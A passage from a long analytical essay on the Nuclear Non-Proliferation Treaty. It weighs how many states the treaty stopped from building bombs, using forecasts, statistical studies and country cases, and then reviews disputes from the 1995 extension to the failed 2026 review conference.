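West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia are hard to classify. All four had officials or politicians who wanted to keep the nuclear option open, but none had a programme to build a national bomb.

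Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, used the most pessimistic count he could find, in which thirty-nine states had at some time engaged in nuclear activities, whether or not they ever decided to seek a bomb. Twenty-eight of them gave up and ten succeeded. Pelopidas says the twenty-eight had ambitions to get a weapon, but his definition could include states that never did, so the number that gave up seeking a bomb is probably smaller. Even so, giving up has been more common than succeeding, and about four-fifths of the world's states never started.

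### Why the forecasts ran high

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters before 1964 assumed countries able to build a bomb would want one. In March 1960 Denis Healey, later the British defence secretary, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Canada had not made any, although Beaton and Maddox estimated that it had been able to since 1957.

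The most systematic outside study of the time had the same weakness of assessing only what countries could do. The National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry in 1960 to find the countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. It listed twelve, and fourteen more that lacked either the technicians or the money. Only France, China and India, from the first list, and South Africa, from the second, ever built a bomb. The assessment may have been quite accurate, but readers wanted to know which countries would build bombs.

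Forecasters also reacted strongly to the most recent nuclear test. Yusuf reports that after India's explosion in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out" their arrival as nuclear powers. Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, built weapons. Nye recalls 1970s forecasts that as many as 46 countries would be separating plutonium from reactor fuel by 1990.

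Pelopidas blames the word "proliferation". The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in April 1961, borrowing it from biology, where cells proliferate by dividing. In Pelopidas's view, the metaphor implies that the spread is a disease, that it happens by itself once the technology exists, and that each case sets off the next. The argument about rivals depended mainly on the last idea, which he tests on Egypt. Egypt's position got much worse between the 1950s and the 1970s, as it lost the 1967 war and learned more about Israel's nuclear programme. It was better equipped than any other Arab state to respond with a programme of its own, yet it gave up its nuclear ambitions.

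He adds that experts remember the countries that confirmed their fears by unexpectedly getting a bomb, and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not. When South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, American intelligence remained suspicious long after the inspectors had finished.

The dates do not quite fit Pelopidas's explanation, however, because Healey's remark, the National Planning Association's study and the first alarming intelligence estimates all came before April 1961. Pelopidas concedes that the metaphor was not the only source of the idea. The metaphor probably does more to explain why high forecasts lasted than how they began.

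An explanation more favourable to the forecasters is that governments acted on their warnings and prevented the predicted spread. Lavoy leans towards this view, writing that non-proliferation became a top priority under President Johnson and that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed considerably as a result. A correct warning that governments heeded can be hard to tell from a mistaken forecast, because in both cases the predicted weapons don't appear.

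Forecasts for dates before the treaty took effect help to partly separate the treaty's influence from the forecasters' error. According to a 1957 American estimate quoted in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010), Sweden was likely to produce its first weapons in about 1961. The State Department's forecast that year was right about only one of the three countries it considered most likely to build weapons, France. Kennedy's figure of ten nuclear states by 1970 implied six newcomers, and there were two. The treaty entered into force only in March 1970, so forecasters were overestimating the number of newcomers about threefold before it had any legal effect.

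The same correction reduces Kennedy's forecast for 1975 from eleven to sixteen new nuclear states to a third of that, or four or five. The actual number was three (China, Israel and India), so the treaty and all other causes would have to account for a difference of only one or two states. The correction may go too far, because American pressure and the talks in Geneva could have restrained some governments before 1970. But it shows that most of the gap between Kennedy's number and the real one may have had nothing to do with the treaty.

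### The conduct nobody can observe

Better forecasts would not settle the matter, because the treaty's effect on a member is a difference between two things:

*effect = chance that the state builds a bomb outside the treaty − chance that it builds one as a member*

We cannot observe what a member of the treaty would have done outside it, and comparing members with non-members does not show how many states the treaty stopped. Potter counts four non-members: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. (South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either.) All four have nuclear weapons, and none of the more than 180 non-nuclear members does. But some of those members, such as Luxembourg and Fiji, probably would not have built nuclear weapons even without the treaty.

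The comparison fails because wanting a bomb is a reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to give up the option, and North Korea left the treaty before it tested. The observed gap between the two groups has two parts:

*observed gap = effect on the members + difference there would have been anyway*

The second part of the gap is the selection effect. If 3 per cent of the members would have built weapons without the treaty, then the treaty stopped about five states, and the other 97 points of the gap are due to selection. If 10 per cent would have, it stopped eighteen. Today's list of nuclear states is equally consistent with both possibilities.

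There is good evidence that selection matters. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, whose work Potter describes, studied when and why states joined between 1968 and 2000. States in safe surroundings, and states that would have found a bomb difficult or expensive to build, joined sooner than those with more to give up. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that the treaty looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits."

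In *The NPT*, Danny Bressler calls the treaty the best historical example of many countries cooperating successfully on a hard problem. But in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he doubts that anyone can measure how much effect it had.

He argues that states join for different reasons. One government never wanted a bomb and joins gladly, since membership brings civil technology and requires it to give up nothing it wanted. Another was planning a bomb but gives in to pressure from its allies or to the fear of becoming an outcast. In a third country, one government joins and its successor regrets it, but stays in because expelling the inspectors would reveal its intentions. The treaty makes a great difference to the second and third countries and none to the first. Yet all three appear in the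 data as members without weapons, and all have reason to claim that they never wanted any.

The ideal experiment would assign treaty membership at random or rerun history without the treaty. Neither is possible, so Bressler suspects that the question of the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call fundamentally unidentified, meaning that no amount of the available data can answer it. The data are also poor. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when these began and ended, and so few states have built weapons that recoding one or two can change a result.

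This helps explain why the statistical studies disagree. Bressler reproduces a count of thirteen studies. In six, treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and in seven the results were mixed or showed no significant relationship. The count is weak evidence either way, because the studies largely reuse the same few countries.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that treaty members were only slightly less likely than non-members to start nuclear weapons programmes. They argued that the treaty also spreads civil nuclear technology, which offsets its restraint. Philipp Bleek found that signing the treaty had no effect on whether a state started a programme, but that members that started one were less likely to finish it.

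The CIA's list of December 1975 offers a rough check on Bleek. Four of the ten countries on it (Iran, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan) had already ratified the treaty, and none of them has built a bomb. Of the six that had not ratified it (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa and Spain), two did build one. Bleek would expect this pattern, but two countries picked at random from the ten would both come from the six one time in three.

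### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

The most serious attempt to deal with selection is Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used data for 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. To identify governments inclined to join anyway, they measured each state's willingness to join treaties in general, then used that and other facts about the state to estimate how likely it was to ratify this treaty.

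They then paired countries that had joined with countries that had not but were very similar in their estimated likelihood of joining and other characteristics. If the matching works, the two groups differ only in membership, and any difference in their conduct is due to the treaty. According to CSIS, they found that the chance of a state pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a reduction of about five-sixths.

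The weak point is the matching, because a government's willingness to sign treaties is not the same as its willingness to do without the bomb. India campaigned for a test ban and joined the 1963 one, but then refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not measure everything that matters, but they calculate that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Bressler accepts this and calls theirs the most credible statistical answer so far. But the factor most likely to be missing is a desire for the bomb, which could be large and which governments take care to conceal.

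Even if the estimate is right, a fall of five-sixths could amount to only a few prevented arsenals. Take forty states, roughly the number in Pelopidas's count, over the thirty years of the study. At the non-members' rate of 6.65 per cent, they would spend about 80 country-years pursuing a bomb, compared with about 14 at the members' rate of 1.14 per cent. If a programme lasts ten years, membership prevents six or seven programmes. About a quarter of the states in Pelopidas's count succeeded, and at that rate six or seven programmes would have produced about two more nuclear states. This is a rough illustration, and it applies an average from matched cases to states that may differ from them.

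Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate could also be too low, because they compare members with outsiders in a world where the treaty exists. Aiken argued for a treaty on the grounds that each state's restraint depends on its neighbours' restraint. If he was right, a country that stayed out in 1975 still had less reason to build a bomb, because the countries around it had promised not to. The treaty would then be restraining both countries in each matched pair, and the comparison would miss that part of its effect. Measuring it would require a second world without the treaty, which is Bressler's problem again.

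### Four countries and the rival explanations

The histories of individual countries can help where statistics cannot, but they also give the strongest support to explanations other than the treaty. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* lists treaties alongside American security commitments and penalties such as sanctions. Nye, in The Jordan Times' *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, calls the future of American alliances the key question. Others point to the cost of a bomb, to domestic politics, or to collusion between the superpowers, each of which restrained its own allies.

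Sweden had the means to build a bomb, and it had no alliance, so a formal guarantee of protection cannot explain its restraint. Its governing party was divided over the bomb and put off a decision. As the delay went on, the armed forces saw more clearly that a bomb would have to be funded from the same budget as aircraft and tanks. By the time Sweden signed the treaty in 1968, little of its weapons programme remained.

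Cost and domestic politics seem to explain why Sweden did not build a bomb, but a treaty had been in prospect since 1961, and the CIA's estimators had expected an agreement to help the Swedish opponents of a bomb. Sagan, quoted by Potter, similarly argues that the treaty can be a tool for domestic opponents of nuclear weapons. If so, the treaty works partly through domestic politics, and one cannot simply separate the effects of the two. Without the treaty, Sweden would probably still have gone without a bomb if nobody else in Europe had built one. It is much less certain that Sweden would have done so if West Germany had built one.

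The alliance restrained **West Germany** before the treaty did. Bonn had promised not to make atomic weapons fourteen years earlier, and American troops protected the country from the Soviet army. A 1960 American estimate predicted that the Europeans would resist the temptation to build nuclear weapons as long as they could believe in American protection. But Pelopidas points out that Britain and France built them under the same protection. West Germany differed in its dependence on other states. It had lost a war, it wanted Soviet consent to reunification, and it could not have replaced the American army.

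West Germany is also the best evidence for superpower collusion, since Washington gave up the Multilateral Force to satisfy Moscow. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a formal model of this kind of bargain. In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler finds the model convincing for the Cold War but notes that the treaty has lasted more than thirty years since then, and that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined in that period. China and France gave up nothing by joining, so they are weak examples, but Argentina and Brazil are fair ones. In the West German case, collusion is hardly a rival explanation to the treaty, because the superpowers colluded through the treaty. Without it, Washington would still have had its troops and its leverage, and a West German bomb would have remained unlikely.

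American pressure mattered most in **South Korea**. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division from the country, and arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. Etel Solingen, whose research Potter discusses, argues that South Korea chose to stay non-nuclear before it ratified the treaty, and not because of it. Her first claim does not fit the dates. South Korea ratified in April 1975 but gave up the French plant only in January 1976, after American officials had warned that the alliance was at stake. Between those dates, the CIA put South Korea on its list of ten.

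She is closer to right on the second point, since ratification plainly did not end the programme. The American guarantee alone did not prevent it either. Park started the programme because he doubted the guarantee and stopped when Washington threatened to withdraw it. Miller, who traced the American change of policy to China's test, argued in 2014 that sanctions work mostly as threats, because countries that depend on the United States give in or never start a programme, while those it ends up sanctioning can withstand the penalties. The treaty helped by giving South Korea's suppliers and the United States a promise to hold South Korea to, but an American government determined to stop Park could have done so without such a promise.

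**South Africa** was outside the treaty and had no alliance to lose. According to Lavoy, it began a crash programme in 1973 and built six bombs that aircraft could carry, though American estimators had thought it would need substantial outside help to do so. Years of sanctions and isolation did not stop it, which is what Miller's argument would predict for a country already isolated.

South Africa ended its weapons programme in 1989, as the war in Angola wound down and white rule approached its end. It then took its bombs apart and joined the treaty in 1991. It clearly joined because it had decided to disarm, and membership was useful because it brought in inspectors who could confirm that the bombs were gone. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan fit the same pattern. Potter, who studied them, found that the treaty was only a secondary influence on their decisions.

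South Africa nevertheless offers some evidence that membership makes a difference. It built six bombs without inspectors in its enrichment plant, and no country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections.

Cost is the weakest of the rival explanations. McNamara expected the number of nuclear states to rise as the price fell. Far more countries can afford a bomb now than in 1963, and the two most recent to build one, Pakistan and North Korea, were poor. Solingen's account of domestic politics fits the evidence better. She finds that governments which depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid the bomb because it would endanger both. That fits South Korea's and Ukraine's retreat from nuclear weapons, but it does not explain why Park started a programme when South Korea depended on exports.

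### The members that cheated

Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria are known or suspected to have worked secretly towards a bomb while they were members of the treaty. Critics take these cases as proof that a promise cannot stop a government that wants the weapon. Bressler replies in the first of his CSIS articles that inspections made such programmes easier to find and stop, and that some governments must never have started for fear of being caught, though nobody can count how many.

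His evidence is strongest for North Korea and Iran, where inspectors revealed a good deal. It is weak for Iraq, where inspectors missed a programme that may have been less than a year from a test when the 1991 war exposed it. They also largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The IAEA tightened its methods after Iraq, so cheating on the treaty is probably easier to detect now than it was when most of the 1960s forecasts reached their target dates.

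North Korea left the treaty three years before its nuclear test in 2006. It might or might not have built the bomb sooner if it had never joined, but because it had joined, it had to withdraw publicly.

### A rough number

Twelve states were the most likely to go further toward a bomb without the treaty: Australia, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Italy, Japan, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and West Germany. Each had a programme, wanted to keep the option open or was on a serious forecaster's list, and all had ratified the treaty by 1981. If the treaty lowered their chances of building a bomb by an average of 10 percentage points, it prevented about one nuclear state, and if it lowered them by 40 points, it prevented about five. An average of 40 looks high because the United States had other ways to stop West Germany and South Korea, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's result and the record of the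 countries under inspection suggest that the treaty had some effect.

One to five is much less than sixteen, but the people who wanted the treaty also worried that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own, and an average hides that risk. An expected total of two could mean that two more countries would almost certainly have built weapons. It could also mean a three-in-four chance that none would have and a one-in-four chance that eight would have, with a West German bomb prompting Sweden and Italy to follow, or a Japanese one prompting South Korea and Taiwan. The Gilpatric Committee feared this second possibility. On that view the treaty was insurance, and the fact that Kennedy's twenty-five nuclear states never appeared does not show whether countries gave up too much for it.

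## Disputes since 1970 over whether the treaty still beats its alternatives

Many of the governments that accepted the treaty in 1968 saw it as a stopgap. They expected the five nuclear powers to start disarming, and the initial twenty-five-year term gave them a date to reconsider the treaty. In the spring of 1995, the members extended it indefinitely, giving up the right to let it expire. Governments and scholars still disagree about whether that was wise and whether anything better could now replace the treaty.

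### The extension of 1995

Article X allowed a majority of the members to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, extend it for one more fixed period, or extend it for a series of periods. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada's proposal for an indefinite extension eventually had the support of 111 states. Indonesia and thirteen other states wanted rolling periods of twenty-five years. Mexico's draft combined an extension with steps towards disarmament.

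Under the rolling plan, a new period would have begun every twenty-five years unless a majority of members decided otherwise. Malaysia, one of the sponsors, said this too would effectively have been an indefinite extension, but with a legal occasion to judge whether the nuclear powers had kept their commitments. The threat to end the treaty was weak because the treaty requires little of the nuclear powers. Ending it would mainly have released the non-nuclear states from their promises to one another, so a government that valued its neighbours' promises could not easily make that threat.

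The nuclear powers nevertheless made concessions to have the treaty extended permanently. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reports that by the third week Canada had signed up at least 90 states, more than half the members, in support of extension. That was enough to win a vote, but a narrow win would have left dozens of members resentful. One participant told Welsh (2016) that many delegations wanted "an indefinite extension plus". The Acronym Institute estimates that as many as a third of the members would not have accepted permanent extension without the accompanying decisions.

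South Africa supplied much of the "plus". It had earlier explored a rolling extension, but it failed to unite other non-aligned states behind the idea and came under pressure from the United States and its allies. It then proposed a set of principles by which members could judge one another. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, list what the members agreed alongside the extension:

- review conferences every five years, which would look forward as well as back;
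- a comprehensive test ban by 1996;
- negotiations on a treaty about fissile material;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals;
- further steps to assure non-nuclear members against nuclear attack;
- a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

India and Sweden had asked for the test ban and the cut-off thirty years earlier.

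On 11 May the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, said that a majority clearly supported indefinite extension and that no vote was needed. No delegation stopped him, but several objected as soon as the decision was made. Malaysia said that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Nigeria still preferred to extend the treaty by rolling periods. Egypt, Syria, Lebanon, Iraq and Libya objected mainly because Israel had a nuclear arsenal and remained outside the treaty, while their own commitments would now be permanent. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), from that afternoon, Tanzania complained that the treaty's imbalances remained intact. The Philippine delegate called the decisions on reviews and principles "sugar-coating".

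Bangladesh's delegate made the best argument for extending the treaty indefinitely. He said that doing so would also extend the nuclear powers' legal duties indefinitely. He added that any doubt about the treaty's future would give states that hadn't joined an excuse to stay out.

The members also disagreed from the first day about whether the extension depended on the other decisions. Iran called it "conditional" on them, while the nuclear powers have treated each decision as independent. The wording favours the nuclear powers, because the extension decision only emphasizes the others, and the extension does not lapse if governments ignore them.

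The promises have been kept unevenly. The test ban treaty opened for signature on time, in 1996, but has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, among them the United States and China, have not. Governments have never seriously negotiated a fissile material treaty, and the Middle East has no nuclear-free zone. But the arsenals have shrunk a great deal. Malaysia's delegate counted 40,000 American and Russian warheads in 1995 and almost 1,200 in the other three arsenals. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's count of 12,241 warheads for all nine nuclear states in January 2025.

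Malaysia had predicted that making the treaty permanent would give the nuclear powers "a carte blanche". That was too gloomy about the size of the arsenals, which shrank, though the end of the Cold War probably did more to cut them than anything the members decided in New York. Malaysia was closer to the truth about deadlines. The nuclear powers met the earliest one, but governments have mostly not carried out the longer lists of promises that the 2000 and 2010 conferences produced.

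### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

Three years after the extension, India tested nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He argued that the extension had made the five arsenals legitimate forever. He wrote that India could have left its nuclear option unused in a world that had not formally accepted nuclear weapons, but not after 1995.

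His phrase "international nuclear apartheid" referred to the countries protected by nuclear weapons as well as the five nuclear powers. He described a band of protected countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok, with Japan, South Korea and Australasia also protected by American weapons. He thought only Africa and southern Asia were left out. If Western governments kept these weapons because deterrence worked, he asked, why would it not work for India? He also accused China of flagrantly violating the treaty by helping Pakistan build its bomb, and Washington of ignoring it. He said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

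Thomas Graham, who had led the American effort to extend the treaty, was one of those who answered. Graham and Shaw (1998) relied on the belief that more nuclear states would harm international security, which had helped win the extension. A writer in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, disputed that India was in danger, arguing that its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved, so it was safer before the tests than ten years earlier. India had also long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

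Apartheid, to which Singh compared the treaty, assigned people a status at birth that they could not escape, whereas states choose to join the treaty and may leave it. The most telling reply to Singh's argument came from South Africa in May 1995, three years before he wrote. South Africa had been a democracy for one year, had dismantled its own bombs, and lay in one of the two regions that Singh described as unprotected. Its delegate, Jele, acknowledged "the inequality inherent in the Treaty" but supported making the treaty permanent because he thought a weaker one would endanger countries like his own.

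States' consent to the treaty does not settle whether it is fair, particularly when a superpower has pressed them to give it. Iraq's delegate complained of unprecedented pressure at the conference, and South Africa had faced some of it. But Singh's remedy did not make the system more equal either. India's tests moved it into the privileged group of states with nuclear weapons but kept the division between that group and other states. Pakistan tested its own weapons seventeen days after India's tests began. If equal security means a bomb for every threatened state, Singh had adopted Waltz's position and would have had to welcome Pakistan's bomb as well as India's.

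The extension also explains the timing of the 1998 tests poorly. India had exploded its first device in 1974, and the rolling plan that lost in 1995 would have left the five arsenals just as legitimate in 1998. Arms Control Today's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential, and to a strong public desire for international recognition. Singh's complaint about China is harder to dismiss, since China had been a member since 1992 and Article I forbids such help. But that is a reason to enforce the treaty, and it does little to show that India would have been safer without one.

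India later got much of what it wanted without joining the treaty. In 2005 the United States moved to allow nuclear trade with India. Kimball and Rydell note that many suppliers then ignored a 1995 principle that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. This gave members such as Brazil and South Africa a new grievance, because they had given up the bomb and accepted full inspection, while India now had both the bomb and nuclear trade.

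### Whether disarmament was ever the central bargain

Singh called the treaty discriminatory. Others say the nuclear powers have broken a contract in which the other members gave up the bomb in return for disarmament. A special issue of the journal International Affairs in May 2007 examined whether such a contract had ever existed. In the opening article, *Nuclear Enlightenment and Counter-Enlightenment*, the political scientist William Walker argued that the United States had long supported a cooperative nuclear order but had abandoned it around the turn of the century. He thought that order was impossible without the treaty.

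In *Enlightenment and nuclear order*, Joachim Krause (2007) of the University of Kiel rejected the idea that most governments had come together in the 1960s and 1970s in a grand enlightened project. The German research institute SWP (2007) reports a related criticism, that Walker idealized deterrence between the superpowers and overlooked how deeply they distrusted each other. In *International nuclear order*, Walker conceded that the word "enlightenment" was fragile but insisted that the treaty was essentially a contract.

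If other states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for disarmament, the nuclear powers' failure to disarm weakens their right to demand that restraint. The Hudson Institute's *Tomorrow's Disarmament Debates* instead treats disarmament as a separate hope, which would let a nuclear-armed government condemn an Iranian bomb without first justifying its own weapons. The paper criticizes American diplomats for treating disarmament, non-proliferation and civil energy as "pillars" that must balance. It quotes the treaty's preamble, which refers to easing international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament and so seems to put the easing of tension first.

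The record of the 1960s supports Krause's account of why the treaty came into being. The Irish Resolution did not call on the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals, the draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the condition governments named most often for renouncing the bomb was that other states do the same.

But Walker has good evidence that disarmament was part of the bargain. Both superpowers voted for Resolution 2028, which called for a balance of obligations, and they added Article VI because other governments pressed for it. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, told the General Assembly's First Committee in April 1968 that the treaty's lasting viability would depend in large part on the success of the Article VI negotiations.

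Disarmament was therefore a secondary term of the treaty, though still a binding one. Most non-nuclear members benefited mainly from each other's promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Disarmament became more important in 1995, when members gave up their chance to end the treaty and received a list of disarmament measures in return. That exchange is much closer to Walker's contract than anything the negotiators signed in 1968.

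### A ban on nuclear weapons for everyone

Malaysia and China told the 1995 conference that the world should outlaw nuclear weapons as it had outlawed chemical and biological ones. Costa Rica stated for the record that it kept the right to seek stricter rules. In 2017, a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the talks that produced stricter rules.

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The new treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than seventy states have joined. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear state that joins must destroy its arsenal, either beforehand or by a set deadline under an agreed plan. Every member has the same duties, as Trivedi had wanted in 1967.

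None of the nine nuclear states took part in the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join, because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they believed had kept the peace in Europe and northern Asia. Opponents also argue that the ban could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires members to keep their existing inspection agreements but not to accept the stricter inspections that the IAEA developed after failing to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. It also has no detailed plan for verifying that a nuclear state has disarmed. Opponents add that public shame influences democracies but has little effect on Russia, China or North Korea, and that a government tired of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could leave it for the ban and still look respectable.

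Supporters say the ban complements the older treaty, because making nuclear weapons illegal is one of the "effective measures" called for in Article VI. Governments banned biological and chemical weapons before they had destroyed them. A state that used the ban as a respectable exit from the older treaty would still be bound by its promise under the ban not to build a bomb, and no state has left this way.

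The supporters have the stronger legal argument, since a government can keep both sets of promises. That does not settle whether the ban could replace the older treaty. In 1967 nobody knew whether the non-nuclear states could write a treaty that bound all states equally by themselves. They have now done so, but the nuclear powers and nearly all their allies have stayed out of it. Sweden voted for the ban, declined to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. China, which had asked for a convention of this kind in 1995, stayed out, and so did India, which had campaigned for one since before Singh's essay. Both could say they wanted a ban negotiated by all the nuclear powers, but that condition lets each power wait for the others.

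### Three failed conferences

The review conferences, which members strengthened in 1995, are supposed to hold the nuclear powers to their commitments. They work by consensus, and the last three ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace each failure to a different dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea dating back to the 1995 bargain. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

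The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April in worse conditions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. According to AP, the United States and Israel had started a war against Iran with airstrikes on 28 February, and President Trump said its aim was to keep Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. The United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had not let inspectors into them since. Iran had enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade but said its programme was civilian.

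The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early and cut it repeatedly. He removed a finding that Iran had failed to comply with its obligations and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. He also removed passages on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected to them. He kept one sentence, at the American delegation's insistence, saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

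Analysts disagree about how much Iran explains the deadlock at the 11th NPT Review Conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes it to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, also thinks the members came remarkably close to agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious talk about disarmament, and notes that several countries were ready to obstruct this time, whereas in 2022 only Russia was.

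Both accounts can be right. The dispute over the sentence on Iran explains why there was no document, but not why the draft had so little in it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, who quarrelled about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons. The last draft asked for "constructive dialogue" that might one day help arms control. Even if Iran and the United States had agreed on the wording, the non-nuclear members would have received a text that committed nobody to negotiate.

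The only thing they would have gained from the draft was a face-to-face discussion of the nuclear powers' reports on their own actions. It would have taken place at the next review conference, which is due in 2031.

The failure changed nobody's legal duties, and the treaty remains in force. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous", and Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but do little to follow through.

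### What Iran's case shows

Iran is the hardest current case for the claim that the treaty makes its members safer. Iran joined and let inspectors in, but its facilities were still bombed by the United States, a nuclear power inside the treaty, and Israel, a nuclear state outside it. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb, and has not been attacked in that way. In 1995 Indonesia's delegate welcomed what he called a prohibition on attacking civilian nuclear facilities, but the principle that members adopted says only that such attacks endanger safety and raise serious legal concerns. An Iranian official who wanted to leave the treaty could cite all of this in support.

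Defenders of the treaty would answer that Iran had not behaved like an ordinary member, since the IAEA's governing board had found that it was breaking its inspection agreement. They would add that the world knew how much uranium Iran had enriched because inspectors had measured it. Without the treaty, Iran could have built a bomb without breaking any promise, and its enemies would have had to guess at its progress.

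That defence applies better to the inspections than to the bombing. The United States attacked Iran in the name of stopping proliferation, and inspectors can no longer observe the most important sites. Other governments now know less about Iran's programme than they did when the treaty was working normally.

Iran's neighbours have different interests from Iran. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow quickly if Iran built a bomb. As long as both countries stay in the treaty, each has some assurance about the other. The treaty failed to protect Iran from attack, but it may still be keeping Saudi Arabia from starting a weapons programme.

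### A broken promise and a bad bargain

Critics of the treaty often do not distinguish the claim that the nuclear powers have broken Article VI from the claim that the other members would be better off without the treaty, though either could be true without the other.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, which goes further than the wording of Article VI. Sagan, who debated Waltz about new nuclear states, has suggested judging the American record by starting from the commitments the United States made at earlier review conferences. He would ask what the other members could justifiably expect and whether Washington evaded the spirit of the bargain.

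By that standard, the nuclear powers had a reasonable defence for some of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated treaties from 1972 to 2010 and dismantled tens of thousands of warheads. The nuclear powers' defence is weak today. At the 2026 conference, the United States called for talks among all five powers, and China replied that it had no interest. China and Russia blamed Washington for failing to negotiate a successor to New START. The nuclear powers also said that international tension hindered disarmament, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Почему США, Россия и другие не договорились на конференции по ядерному оружию* (2026). The preamble gives that excuse some support, but the governments making it are most responsible for the tension.

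Even if the charge is true, a non-nuclear member that stopped keeping its own promise in response would be punishing the wrong countries. If Brazil built a bomb because the United States had broken Article VI, Argentina would have more to fear than the United States. This is why governments can accuse the nuclear powers of bad faith and still stay in the treaty. Malaysia did both in a single speech in 1995. After the failure of 2026, Ireland issued a statement for the New Agenda Coalition, which also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The statement criticized the nuclear powers' inflexibility and asked them for leadership.

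A critic who argues that members would be better off without the treaty has to describe the world that would follow. Most inspection agreements last only as long as a state belongs to the treaty, so they would end with it. Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia have their own treaties against nuclear weapons, which would survive and also call for inspection. Europe, the Middle East and Northeast Asia have no such treaties, and they contain nearly all the countries people worry about. Even if the Non-Proliferation Treaty has stopped only a few states from getting nuclear weapons so far, ending it would remove that restraint from the regions where a few more are most likely to seek them.

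*Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026), from the British research group BASIC, argues that the perceived imbalance between the nuclear powers and the rest erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis does. If enough members felt cheated and left, the nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm would have destroyed the treaty's benefit. So far, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, and it did so to build its own bomb, not out of disappointment with the disarmament pledge in Article VI.

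### What each side would have instead

| Who | What they want done with the treaty | What they name as the better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep it | Arms control talks among all five nuclear powers |
| Russia and China | Keep it | Another year of the New START limits, and a new American–Russian agreement |
| New Agenda Coalition | Keep it and hold the nuclear powers to it | The same treaty, with the disarmament promises kept |
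| Supporters of the 2017 ban | Keep it alongside the ban | A ban that every nuclear state has joined |
| India | Stay outside | Disarmament by everyone; until then, its own arsenal |
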